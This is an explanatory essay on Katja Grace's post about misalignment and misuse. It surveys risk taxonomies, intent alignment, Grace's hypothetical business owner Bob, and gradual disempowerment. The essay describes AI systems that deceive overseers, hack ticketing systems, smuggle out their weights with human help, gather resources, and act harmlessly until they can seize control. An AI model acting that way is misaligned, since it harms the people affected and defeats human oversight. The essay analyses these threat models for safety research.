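# Katja Grace on misalignment, misuse and whose values shape the future

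## The usual categories of AI disaster

Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* is a blog post of about 450 words on how people classify the disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Grace published it on the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet on 18 November 2020. It also appeared on the forum LessWrong and on the site of AI Impacts, an AI forecasting project that Grace co-founded. Time magazine has listed Grace among the 100 most influential people in AI, according to Grace's website. Grace ends the post by thanking Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, for the conversation that led to it.

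Grace notes that people who write about AI risk often classify possible disasters as misuse, misalignment or accident. Misuse, in Grace's definition, means that the people involved wanted the bad outcome. Misalignment means that the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. An accident is a bad outcome that those in power did not want and that happened through error. Grace finds these categories less helpful for thinking about specific scenarios, particularly one in which a business owner knowingly adopts an AI system that is good for the business and bad for the distant future.

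All three definitions sort a disaster by who wanted it, which is easy to settle in simple cases. When a criminal uses AI to fake a recording of somebody's voice for a phishing attack, the criminal wants to deceive the victim and the AI does what the criminal asks, so it is misuse. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a small-scale example of misalignment in which a user asks an AI system to book cinema tickets. The system hacks into the ticketing system and takes seats that other people already hold, which the user may never have thought of. When a self-driving car misreads the road and hits another car, nobody wanted the crash, so it is an accident.

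But the definitions refer to different people. Misuse depends on the wishes of "the people involved", misalignment on the wishes of the AI's creators, and accident on the wishes of whoever is in power. The difference hardly matters in a case with one criminal or one car. With thousands of participants, some may have wanted the result and others not, and the definitions don't specify whose wishes count.

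### The structural perspective

Twenty-one months before Grace's post, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already found what they described as the field's prevailing split, between misuse and accidents, too narrow. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they counted as an accident any harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, which includes most of what Grace calls misalignment.

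On their account, each perspective places responsibility differently and leads to different remedies. Analysts who worry about misuse focus on a malicious person and ask how to change that person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. They borrow from fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can help or harm, and discuss whether someone should review AI research before publication. Analysts who worry about accidents focus on the system and its engineer. They want the engineer to be more patient and cautious, and they want systems that humans can understand and that do not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions.

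Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both groups tend to look only at the last step in the chain of causes. Their main example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped cause the war because interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This pushed governments towards war even when they saw themselves as acting defensively. No one misused the railways, and the trains ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that a technology can do harm in this way.

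Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective. Structural risk arises from incentives, competition and institutions rather than from one actor's malice or one system's failure. The test is whether the risk would fall much if the person or system closest to the harm behaved differently, for example if a user were less malicious or an engineer more careful. If it would, the misuse or accident perspective is useful. If the risk would stay about the same because someone else in the same position would have done much the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

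AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missiles, for instance, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if neither side used an AI weapon. They add that it remains to be seen how plausible this is. The existing situation also shapes how people build and use AI. Military planners may know that an autonomous weapon is prone to accidents and field it anyway, because they expect their adversaries to gain an advantage in speed.

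Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to ask, among other things, whether a new technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance. The first trade-off is close to Grace's topic, because a person can gain from an AI system, understand what it does and bear no ill will towards anybody, while most of the harm falls on other people. Grace's post does not mention Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, so the resemblance is no evidence that one led to the other.

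Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a perspective and asked analysts to use it alongside the other two. The last step in an event can be an accident even when its origins are structural. Later authors have often used the term instead as a third category for whatever doesn't fit the first two.

### The categories in 2025 and 2026

The old vocabulary is still in use. The fullest recent version comes from Google DeepMind, the AI company where Dafoe now works. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, set out how the company means to avoid harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They identify four areas of risk.

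| Area | Definition | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets the system's help in attacking critical infrastructure | Keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The system gives answers that convince its human overseers, though it knows them to be wrong | Better oversight in training, then monitoring and limited access, as for an untrusted insider |
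| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that they would do so | A system that runs a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and release in stages |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control | New norms and institutions, usually designed for the particular risk |

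The definition of structural risks is close to the 2019 counterfactual test. The definitions of misuse and misalignment look like Grace's, since each depends on who has bad intent, but Shah and colleagues draw the lines there for a different reason. They want to group together the paths to harm that similar measures can block, and intent matters because defending against a bad human takes different measures from defending against a bad AI.

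They also say that the four areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and some risks may fall outside all of them. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This case involves both misuse and misalignment, and they advise starting with the measures for both.

Shah and colleagues' definitions are far from the everyday idea of wanting something. They count an AI system as "knowing" that it is doing harm if the harmful output has a cause that the designers would not endorse and that the system could in principle predict. The cause must therefore be present in the system or its training, but the system need not be able to put it into words. A system that scores loan applications and has picked up a bias against minority applicants is misaligned in this sense, though few people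 would say that it wants to discriminate. If the reason for the harm lies outside the system, the harm is a mistake. Their example is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so.

Misuse and misalignment are also both defined as departures from the developer's intent, which makes sense for a company deciding how to protect its own products. A developer who deliberately builds and runs a harmful system therefore fits neither definition, although in Grace's terms this would plainly be misuse.

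Most of the paper deals with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm. They set structural risks aside because a developer can do much less about them, though they expect better alignment methods to help indirectly by giving regulators more to require of a model. The company's technical plan therefore offers little for structural risks, the area closest to Grace's scenario. The company's public summary, by Dragan and colleagues, lists the same four areas but calls mistakes "accidents".

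The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents governments with a similar scheme. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and include effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability, such as made-up facts, and the loss of human control over AI, two problems that Grace's definitions would put in separate categories.

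Academic work also distinguishes misalignment from misuse, the two categories in Grace's title. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but that aligned AGI also brings a substantial risk, because humans could misuse it catastrophically. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that many current ones plausibly make misuse more dangerous. If they are right, a remedy for one category can add to the risk in another, so the categories need to be judged together.

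### Intent alignment

A precise definition of alignment makes it easier to see how an aligned system could be dangerous. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a widely used definition, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano called this property intent alignment in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). In the same interview, he described the stereotypical failure as a system that wants many paperclips to exist in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

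The definition covers an AI's motives but not its competence. Suppose an AI assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. The definition therefore puts most errors outside the alignment problem. Shah and colleagues later made a similar distinction between mistakes and misalignment.

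The definition also leaves out everyone except the operator. A system can be fully intent-aligned with a fraudster, which does the fraud's victims no good. The word "aligned" on its own can easily blur the difference between an AI system doing what its operator wants and the result being good for everyone else.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. He thinks it is probably a mistake to say that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to have as many descendants as possible. The same difficulty applies to Grace's definition of misalignment, which also requires that the AI wanted the outcome.

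Christiano argues for such a narrow definition partly on practical grounds. A broader one would be defensible, Christiano writes, but would include much less urgent problems that probably need totally different techniques. Although the definition is about what a system is trying to do, Christiano chose its boundary partly by considering which problems have similar solutions.

### Sorting by wishes and sorting by remedies

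The two ways of sorting can lead to different conclusions about the same event. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

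The crash was an accident in the sense that nobody wanted the death, but that label is little help in finding a remedy. Better vision would not have helped while the brake was off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers might have helped, but so might regulation and legal liability that changed what the engineers stood to gain by taking the risk. Classified by remedy, the crash belongs in at least two categories.

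This is not a problem for Shah and colleagues, who expect many real cases to be mixtures and combine the measures. Mixtures are harder to classify by whose wishes led to the outcome, because the definitions of misuse and misalignment each assume that it was one side's. If a human and an AI system both get what they want from an arrangement that leaves everyone else worse off, the outcome can't be traced to just one of them.

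## Grace's argument and the case of Bob

Grace tests the categories of misalignment and misuse on a hypothetical case. Suppose companies can buy autonomous AI systems that plan business strategy. The systems are profitable, so many companies adopt them. In the long run, however, the systems gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name.

Bob owns a business and is considering whether to get one of these systems. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it, and the difference will change his life. Bob suspects that if people keep making such purchases, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably won't hesitate, since businesses don't hesitate to use petrol vehicles even when the people involved sincerely expect climate change to be catastrophic centuries from now.

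Eventually the systems do control everything, and they devote all the resources in the universe to many thriving 21st-century businesses. Grace considers this future worthless. She asks whether it came about through misuse, misalignment or accident, and each label fits somebody involved.

| Party | What they wanted | Their part in the outcome | Label that fits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and other owners | A thriving business | Bought the systems, suspecting where this would lead | Misuse |
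| The AI systems | Certain businesses to succeed in name | Gathered resources until they controlled everything | Misalignment |
| Makers and legislators | Presumably not this outcome | Let the decision fall to people like Bob | Accident |
| Everyone else, including future people | Presumably a future worth having | None | None of the three |

None of the labels fits the whole event. "Misuse" leaves out the AI systems, whose strange goals the universe ends up serving. "Misalignment" leaves out the owners, who had a fair idea of what they were buying. "Accident" suggests a mistake, but the owners and the systems both achieved their goals. The people in the last row lose the most, though they had no part in the choice. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

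Grace makes three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that a single disaster can fall under several categories. The second is that an outcome produced by several parties' choices need not result from any one party's values. The third is that such cases are a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a rare exception.

The table shows that a disaster can fall under several categories, but not how often the overlap would matter. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and codes most of them by whether a human or an AI system was the cause. It puts 21% of the coded risks in a leftover group, for those caused by humans and AI systems together or whose cause was unclear. So at most about a fifth of the coded risks resemble Bob's case in having both causes, and some of those may be vaguely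 described. The original classifications rarely covered how humans and AI systems interact, so the figure is better evidence of how people write about AI risk than of how disasters would happen.

### The trade between Bob and the AI

Grace describes this as a trade in which Bob gets a great business and the AI gets the future. Both do better by their own standards, and the rest of the world does worse. Bob can be generous because he is giving away distant resources that he doesn't own or care about.

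Ordinary trades can also work like this. A factory and its customers may both gain from cheap goods while people downstream live with the waste. Bob's case is unusual because the technology also creates one of the trading partners. Before anyone built the business-strategy systems, nobody wanted to fill the universe with 21st-century businesses. The systems introduced that goal and gave Bob a reason to serve it.

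Grace concludes that it may make no sense to ask which single party's values an outcome came from. Grace accepts that the values manifest at the end are those of the AI systems, which easily answers the question in the post's title. It is harder to say whose values explain how the world got there, because the systems gained control only through the choices of people like Bob. Even a future that closely matches the systems' values can depend on what those people were willing to give up.

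### Wanting an outcome and accepting it

Whether Bob counts as a misuser depends on the word "wanted" in Grace's definition of misuse. Bob wants a thriving business. He foresees the worthless future and accepts it, but he doesn't aim at it, and he would presumably be just as happy to have the business without the takeover. On a strict reading, then, Bob is not a misuser. That leaves the AI systems as the only party that wanted the outcome, so the disaster looks like plain misalignment.

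Philosophers have long distinguished between harm a person intends and harm a person merely foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other attacks a military target, knowing the bombs will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Many people think only the second pilot's attack could be permissible. Bob is like the second pilot, since the harm doesn't help him get what he wants.

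This doesn't excuse Bob, who can be seriously to blame for the outcome without having wanted it. Under the doctrine, a person's goal must be good enough to justify the harm they foresee, and plausible versions also require them to look for less harmful alternatives. One thriving business doesn't justify the loss of the whole human future, and Bob doesn't seem to look for alternatives.

Ordinary usage is less strict about intention. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. The chairman learns that it will harm the environment and replies that he doesn't care. Of those who heard this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, 77% said he did not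 help it intentionally. The chairman closely resembles Bob, so most people would probably say Bob gave the future away intentionally.

People might not say that the chairman wanted to harm the environment. Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, report that the answer changes with the wording. In one study of the harmful programme, 64% of people said the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", but only 27% said it was his "intention" to do so. In another, researchers asked whether he had a desire to harm it, and the average answer was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly towards no. Grace's "wanted" is closer to "desire" than to "intentionally".

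Some philosophers suspect that people call the harm intentional only because they want to blame the chairman. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler gave 67 participants other ways to express blame. About 52% still agreed most with a statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Only 21% preferred a statement that he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame. So people do seem to mean that the harm was intentional, though this doesn't settle whether the chairman wanted it.

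Criminal law distinguishes mental states that fall between wanting a result and causing it by mistake. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, people act purposely if the result is their conscious object, knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain, and recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. Grace first writes that Bob "suspects" what will happen and later supposes that he chose it "knowingly". A suspicion falls short of practical certainty, so recklessness is the closer match. Even recklessness is debatable, because the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, and in Grace's story hardly any owner would behave differently from Bob.

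Grace's definitions don't cover these intermediate states. Misuse applies to people who wanted the harm and accident applies to error, but Bob foresees the harm and goes ahead. This supports Grace's complaint about the categories, although it weakens the remark that Bob's choice "sounds like misuse".

The strict reading also raises a problem about the AI systems. They want businesses to succeed, so the loss of everything else could count as a side effect for them too, unless spending every resource on businesses is the same thing as leaving none for anything else. Philosophers have found it hard to say when a harm is so close to a plan that anyone who intends the plan must intend the harm. If the loss is only a side effect, nobody wanted the worthless future, yet it didn't happen through error either.

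Grace's own wording suggests a looser reading, because it compares two whole outcomes. Grace writes that Bob "liked it more than" a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. The philosopher Andrew Peet defends a similar view of intention in *Contrastive Intentions*. In Peet's example, a billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers that a family is inside and reluctantly carries on for the money. Peet holds that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would spare them if he could still earn the money.

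In the same way, Bob can choose a worthless future in which his business thrives over a good future in which it struggles, without choosing it because it is worthless. If "wanted" means "preferred to the available alternative", Bob is a misuser, provided those really were his alternatives. But so are many other people, including anyone who drives a petrol car while expecting it to contribute to a catastrophe. A category that includes both these drivers and a criminal who fakes voices is not much help in choosing a remedy.

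### How natural is Bob's choice?

Grace calls the scenario likely but does not estimate how likely. Her main support is the comparison with petrol vehicles, which fits Bob's side of the trade well. People do accept large benefits now in exchange for harm that mostly falls on others much later, and they can do so without malice.

The comparison with a car doesn't support Grace's claims about the AI, because a car has no goals and doesn't accumulate influence. Grace assumes that business-strategy systems have lasting goals that differ from what people care about, and that they will keep gaining power for centuries without anyone stopping them. Both must be true for Bob's purchase to deprive the world of its future.

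Two later works give more detail on why companies might adopt such systems, though neither is known to draw on Grace's post. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI keeps making tasks cheaper to carry out, but checking the results still takes human time. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing. It then becomes rational for each firm to deploy agents that nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the profit while the wider economy bears the risk.

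In this model, unchecked agents use real resources to produce work that scores well on what firms measure but isn't what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call the result "counterfeit utility". They warn of an economy with enormous output on paper and shrinking real benefit, which is close to Grace's businesses that succeed in name only. But their firms can't afford to find out what the agents are doing, while Bob has a good idea of what he's getting and buys anyway. They also think the outcome is avoidable, for example if the law makes firms pay for the risks they create. The model explains why a firm might make Bob's choice, but it doesn't show how likely a lost future is.

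The same pressure may exist outside business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humanity might lose influence step by step, similarly argues that whole societies could drift away from human interests even if AI systems don't scheme or grab power. Companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, and states compete to develop AI for economic and strategic advantage. Some individuals try to reduce the stigma around close relationships with AI. These incentives are likely to grow as AI systems become more useful.

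All this makes Grace's claim plausible if "natural" means that the disaster could happen without a villain or an unusual blunder. If it means "probable", the claim also depends on what goals AI systems will have and how firmly people will keep control of them, and the economic argument can't settle either question.

### Spreading values without taking control

In Bob's case, human values stay the same and lose out. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (Grace, 2024) considers how AI systems might change the values themselves. Grace points out that a system with unusual values has options besides hiding its motives until it is strong enough to take over the world, which is what people who worry about AI often imagine. It has these options because what people like changes all the time. They may admire opera and delicate manners in one period and rock and roll in another.

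Grace's example is a system that wants red vertical stripes to appear near the letter X. It could design a flag or an emoji with that pattern, or invent a slang word for it. A system that talks to billions of people every day could also speak as if its values were normal, or imply that elites hold them. Grace thinks that for systems more powerful than an ordinary person but too weak to take over the world, these methods are probably more promising than waiting.

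The argument is partly about expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Grace suggests that a system that takes over 1% of the world might get 1% of the future in expectation. It might lose its share in a long conflict between different sets of values, but if somebody eventually ends up with everything, it might be that system. A 1% chance of the whole future has the same expected size as a guaranteed 1% of it, and Grace sees no clear reason to put the system's chance above or below 1%. On this reasoning, complete control has no special advantage over a partial share.

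If Grace is right, there may be less scheming than many people expect, because a system that promotes its values openly is easier to notice. But powerful attempts to change human values might begin well before any AI could take over the world. At worst, Grace writes, people could lose everything they value before a takeover was close.

It is harder to say whose values prevail if AI influences what people want. Grace's earlier definitions of misuse and misalignment compare an outcome with what humans wanted, which works only if those wants are independent of the AI. If AI systems slowly persuade people to want a future full of 21st-century businesses, the people living in that future will have what they want, and the outcome may not count as a disaster under these definitions.

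Grace attaches several caveats to *Partial value takeover without world takeover*. The argument may apply only to people's surface preferences, not their deeper values, and Grace admits to not having thought it through at length. Some changes might also be harmless. If AI gradually altered the symbols people use to satisfy some obscure urge of its own, people could still talk to one another and everyone might gain.

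A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Partial value takeover without world takeover* thought that the danger depends on how "grabby" the AI's values are. A system that is content with a good number of red stripes can share the world with people who want other things, but one that wants all humans to spend all their time making stripes cannot. Bob's systems are grabby because they keep going until every resource in the universe serves a business. If they had stopped once Bob's business was safe, his purchase would have done very little harm to the rest of the world.

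## Would solving one problem have been enough?

In a short LessWrong discussion of Grace's post, one commenter said they had understood "accident" to mean only that the AI system's operator didn't want the bad outcome, a definition that includes misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the word in much the same way. But the commenter agreed with Grace that realistic disasters rarely have a single root cause.

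Another commenter thought both categories could still identify useful work, even when a disaster doesn't fit neatly into either. Bob's story would go well if people solved the problem normally called misalignment, or if they solved the one normally called misuse.

Grace's own account supports this defence. She writes that the outcome depended on both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment. If so, removing either would have prevented the disaster, even though it may be impossible to say which of the two it really was. But the solutions that researchers are working on would have to remove at least one of the things Bob's disaster depended on.

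### An AI that works for Bob

A third commenter doubted this for alignment. Suppose researchers solve intent alignment, so that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants. Bob could still buy a business-strategy system, and he would be more likely to, because it would really be trying to help his business succeed. On this view, alignment research would improve the product without preventing the disaster.

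Another commenter answered that an aligned system would eventually hand control of all its resources to Bob, and found it hard to see how that could make the future worthless, even if every human had such a system. The future Grace describes is worthless because the systems in it have goals that no person shares. An aligned system has no separate goal to use the distant future for, so Bob has nobody to trade that future to. He or his heirs might end up absurdly rich, and the world might be very unequal, but people would still decide what to do with it.

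The two commenters seem to have different systems in mind. The optimist imagines an AI aligned with Bob, who wants a thriving business because of the life it gives him. The pessimist's example is an AI that helps the business succeed. If a system is aligned with the business and treats Bob as just one of its officers, it could serve the company faithfully for centuries and end up close to Grace's outcome, in which companies flourish but nobody benefits. Solving alignment is therefore enough to save Bob's future if the AI is aligned with people, but may not be if it is aligned with a company.

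Someone else asked whether Bob had used the misalignment in his favour, then worried that this made him sound like he had gamed the system when he was really facing a trade-off. The worry seems right. Bob puts up with the misalignment because the system is profitable, and a system aligned with him would have suited him at least as well.

### A lawful customer

The defence is weaker for misuse. Shah and colleagues' main remedy is to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. Bob isn't a bad actor in this sense, because he runs a legal business and pays for the product. He doesn't meet their definition of misuse either, because he uses the product for its advertised purpose, as the developer intended.

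Some evidence suggests that people can hand over too much to AI without any malice. For *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, studied about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. The users actively asked Claude what to do or what to write, rather than being passively manipulated, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

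Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The study is only loosely comparable to Bob's case because it mostly concerns personal advice and measures potential rather than confirmed harm. But Bob's purchase would pose the same difficulty for a safeguard because it looks harmless on its own.

To stop Bob, somebody would have to ban the product, tax it or make its buyers pay for the damage. People could call this "solving misuse", but the term would then cover a large part of economic regulation. The work researchers usually do under that name would not stop Bob from buying the product.

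### Whether Bob has a choice

One commenter objected that Bob can't choose between the two futures in Grace's story. If he refuses the AI, other people will still use it, so his business fails and AI takes over anyway. He might prefer to sign a contract forbidding the use of such AI if he knew everybody else would sign too. The commenter suspected that most people who really expected a takeover would feel this way, and that most opponents of the contract would be people who didn't think a takeover was likely, perhaps because their incentives had led them to deceive themselves.

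This would make Bob's case a coordination failure, in which each party makes its best choice given what the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had reached an agreement. Another commenter proposed adding this to Grace's list as a fourth failure mode, "Moloch". The name comes from the Hebrew Bible, where it is associated with child sacrifice. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* popularized it on LessWrong as shorthand for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value.

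An example with invented numbers shows how the commenter's Bob differs from Grace's. Suppose there are 100 firms, and each can adopt a business-strategy AI. Adopting gains a firm 10 but does long-term damage that reduces every firm's future value by 0.5, including the adopter's. Each firm multiplies future value by a weight, *w*, which ranges from 0 (the firm ignores the future) to 1 (it cares about the future as much as the present).

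Whatever the other firms do, a firm gains 10 − 0.5*w* by adopting. This is never less than 9.5, so every firm adopts. Each firm then suffers the damage from all 100 adoptions and ends up with 10 − 50*w*. If all firms were banned from adopting, each would get 0, so a firm prefers the ban only if *w* is above 0.2.

| Weight on the future (*w*) | Gain from adopting, whatever others do | Result if all 100 adopt | Prefers a universal ban? |
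|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 5 | No |
| 0.2 | 9.9 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 9.75 | −15 | Yes |
| 1 | 9.5 | −40 | Yes |

Below 0.2, the firm's owner is like Grace's Bob, who likes the deal even when everyone takes it. Above 0.2, the owner is like the commenter's Bob, who regrets the whole situation. Both buy the AI, so their purchases don't reveal the difference. They would respond differently only if someone offered them a binding ban.

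The commenter had a point in comparing self-deception to not valuing the future, because the two have the same effect. A firm that gives the future full weight but expects only a tenth of the true damage makes the same calculation as a firm that estimates the damage correctly but gives the future a weight of 0.1.

The two Bobs need different remedies, however. Firms above the threshold want a ban and need help agreeing on one and enforcing it. Firms below it would lobby against a ban, so pressure for one would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from legislators acting for people who own no firm but have to live in the future. The example doesn't count the harm to those people. "Moloch" suits the commenter's version of the case, but Grace's version is mainly an externality.

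Coordination failure also doesn't replace misalignment as an explanation. The loss of 0.5 comes from systems that keep resources for their own purposes. If they returned everything to their owners, much of this loss would disappear, along with most of the reason for a ban. Competition explains why firms would buy misaligned systems even when they would all rather not. It is harder to say whether competition could ruin the future if the systems were aligned, and two longer accounts of AI catastrophe suggest different answers.

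### Getting what you can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what might happen if people fail to solve intent alignment. It has two parts, and Bob's systems have something in common with both.

In the first part, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between measurable goals and harder-to-measure ones because trial and error works well for the measurable ones. Companies increasingly make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces create a false sense of security and suppress complaints.

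For a while, people notice these problems and fix them by choosing better measures or adding restrictions. Eventually the system becomes too complex for humans to reason about, and the repairs depend on AI that pursues some other measurable goal. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and they may never all agree that things have gone badly wrong. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. States are then in the same position as the 100 firms, except that there is no government above them to impose a ban.

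In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence. This could happen because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so these systems score as highly as systems that have the intended goal. Christiano doesn't know how common they would be but finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless. Once so much depends on automation that people couldn't recover from a widespread failure, the systems no longer have a reason to behave. People might lose control during a war or a natural disaster, or quietly, when military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out.

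Grace's systems resemble the influence-seekers because they are profitable while they gather resources. Their goal, businesses that succeed in name, resembles a measure that no longer tracks what people cared about. But Bob has a fair idea of where his purchase leads, while educated people in the first part of Christiano's account can't tell whether events are going well or badly.

Christiano attributes both parts to a failure of intent alignment, so his account supports the commenter who thought solving misalignment would be enough. Competition makes the failure harder to stop, but the systems' wrong goals cause the damage.

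### Losing influence without a takeover

Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, calls Christiano's post a precursor of the later argument that humans could lose control gradually. The main statement of that argument is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also published as a position paper at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They think this loss of control could become permanent.

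The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures currently depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. This dependence gives people some power over institutions, even badly run ones. If AI becomes better and cheaper than humans at most of this work, competition pushes companies and states to replace people.

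People then lose influence over the economy, culture and government at the same time. They earn less and make fewer economic decisions. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Governments get their revenue from AI and no longer need their citizens' work or cooperation. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that have replaced their workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a public that has grown used to AI is less likely to object.

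*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to states that depend on oil income and so have less reason to look after their people. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which share some of their oil income with their citizens while giving them little say in government. The comparison is better evidence that people could lose political power than that they would become poor.

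In Grace's story, the AI systems have a strange goal from the start. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the trouble comes from institutions that stop needing people, and the AI systems might be following those institutions' instructions. If this is right, intent alignment might not be enough to prevent a bad future.

### Davidson's objection

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is probably the most detailed criticism. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own capital, and aligned AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn their own income, governments can tax it. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume.

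Davidson also asks how the most powerful people could lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. Aligned AI advisers would truthfully warn them if they were about to lose everything, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. Davidson accepts that most other people might lose their power. But the disempowerment of all humans after alignment is solved seems to Davidson about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

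Kulveit replied that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI system reliably carries out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, but not if it means roughly that the system "does what the developer wants and approves". Kulveit expects institutions to align their AI systems with institutional interests, not with the people nominally in charge. A government's AI might serve the state, and officials would just rubber-stamp its decisions. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

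Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century, when the king had a say in the taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer has much say in the taxes or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that this history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual, peaceful change. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and their successors overthrew James II. On this reading, later kings gave up their remaining powers to avoid the same fate.

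Davidson wasn't persuaded, arguing that if officials could see that the state's AI was making them irrelevant, they could change its goals. And if the AI really served the state, it should pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. The LessWrong exchange over Bob's AI involved the same disagreement. Davidson assumes that somewhere a person can still tell the system what to do, while Kulveit thinks that even today leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. AI aligned with individual people would prevent most of the disaster, but it is less clear that companies and governments would choose to build it.

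### People who would take Bob's deal

Davidson also tried to construct the best version of the opposing case, and it comes close to Grace's. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they do have preferences. To keep up with everyone else, people have to deploy systems that direct more than 99% of the value to what the AI wants and leave them less than 1%. People become more short-sighted, adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and prefer AI that doesn't remind them of what they are giving up.

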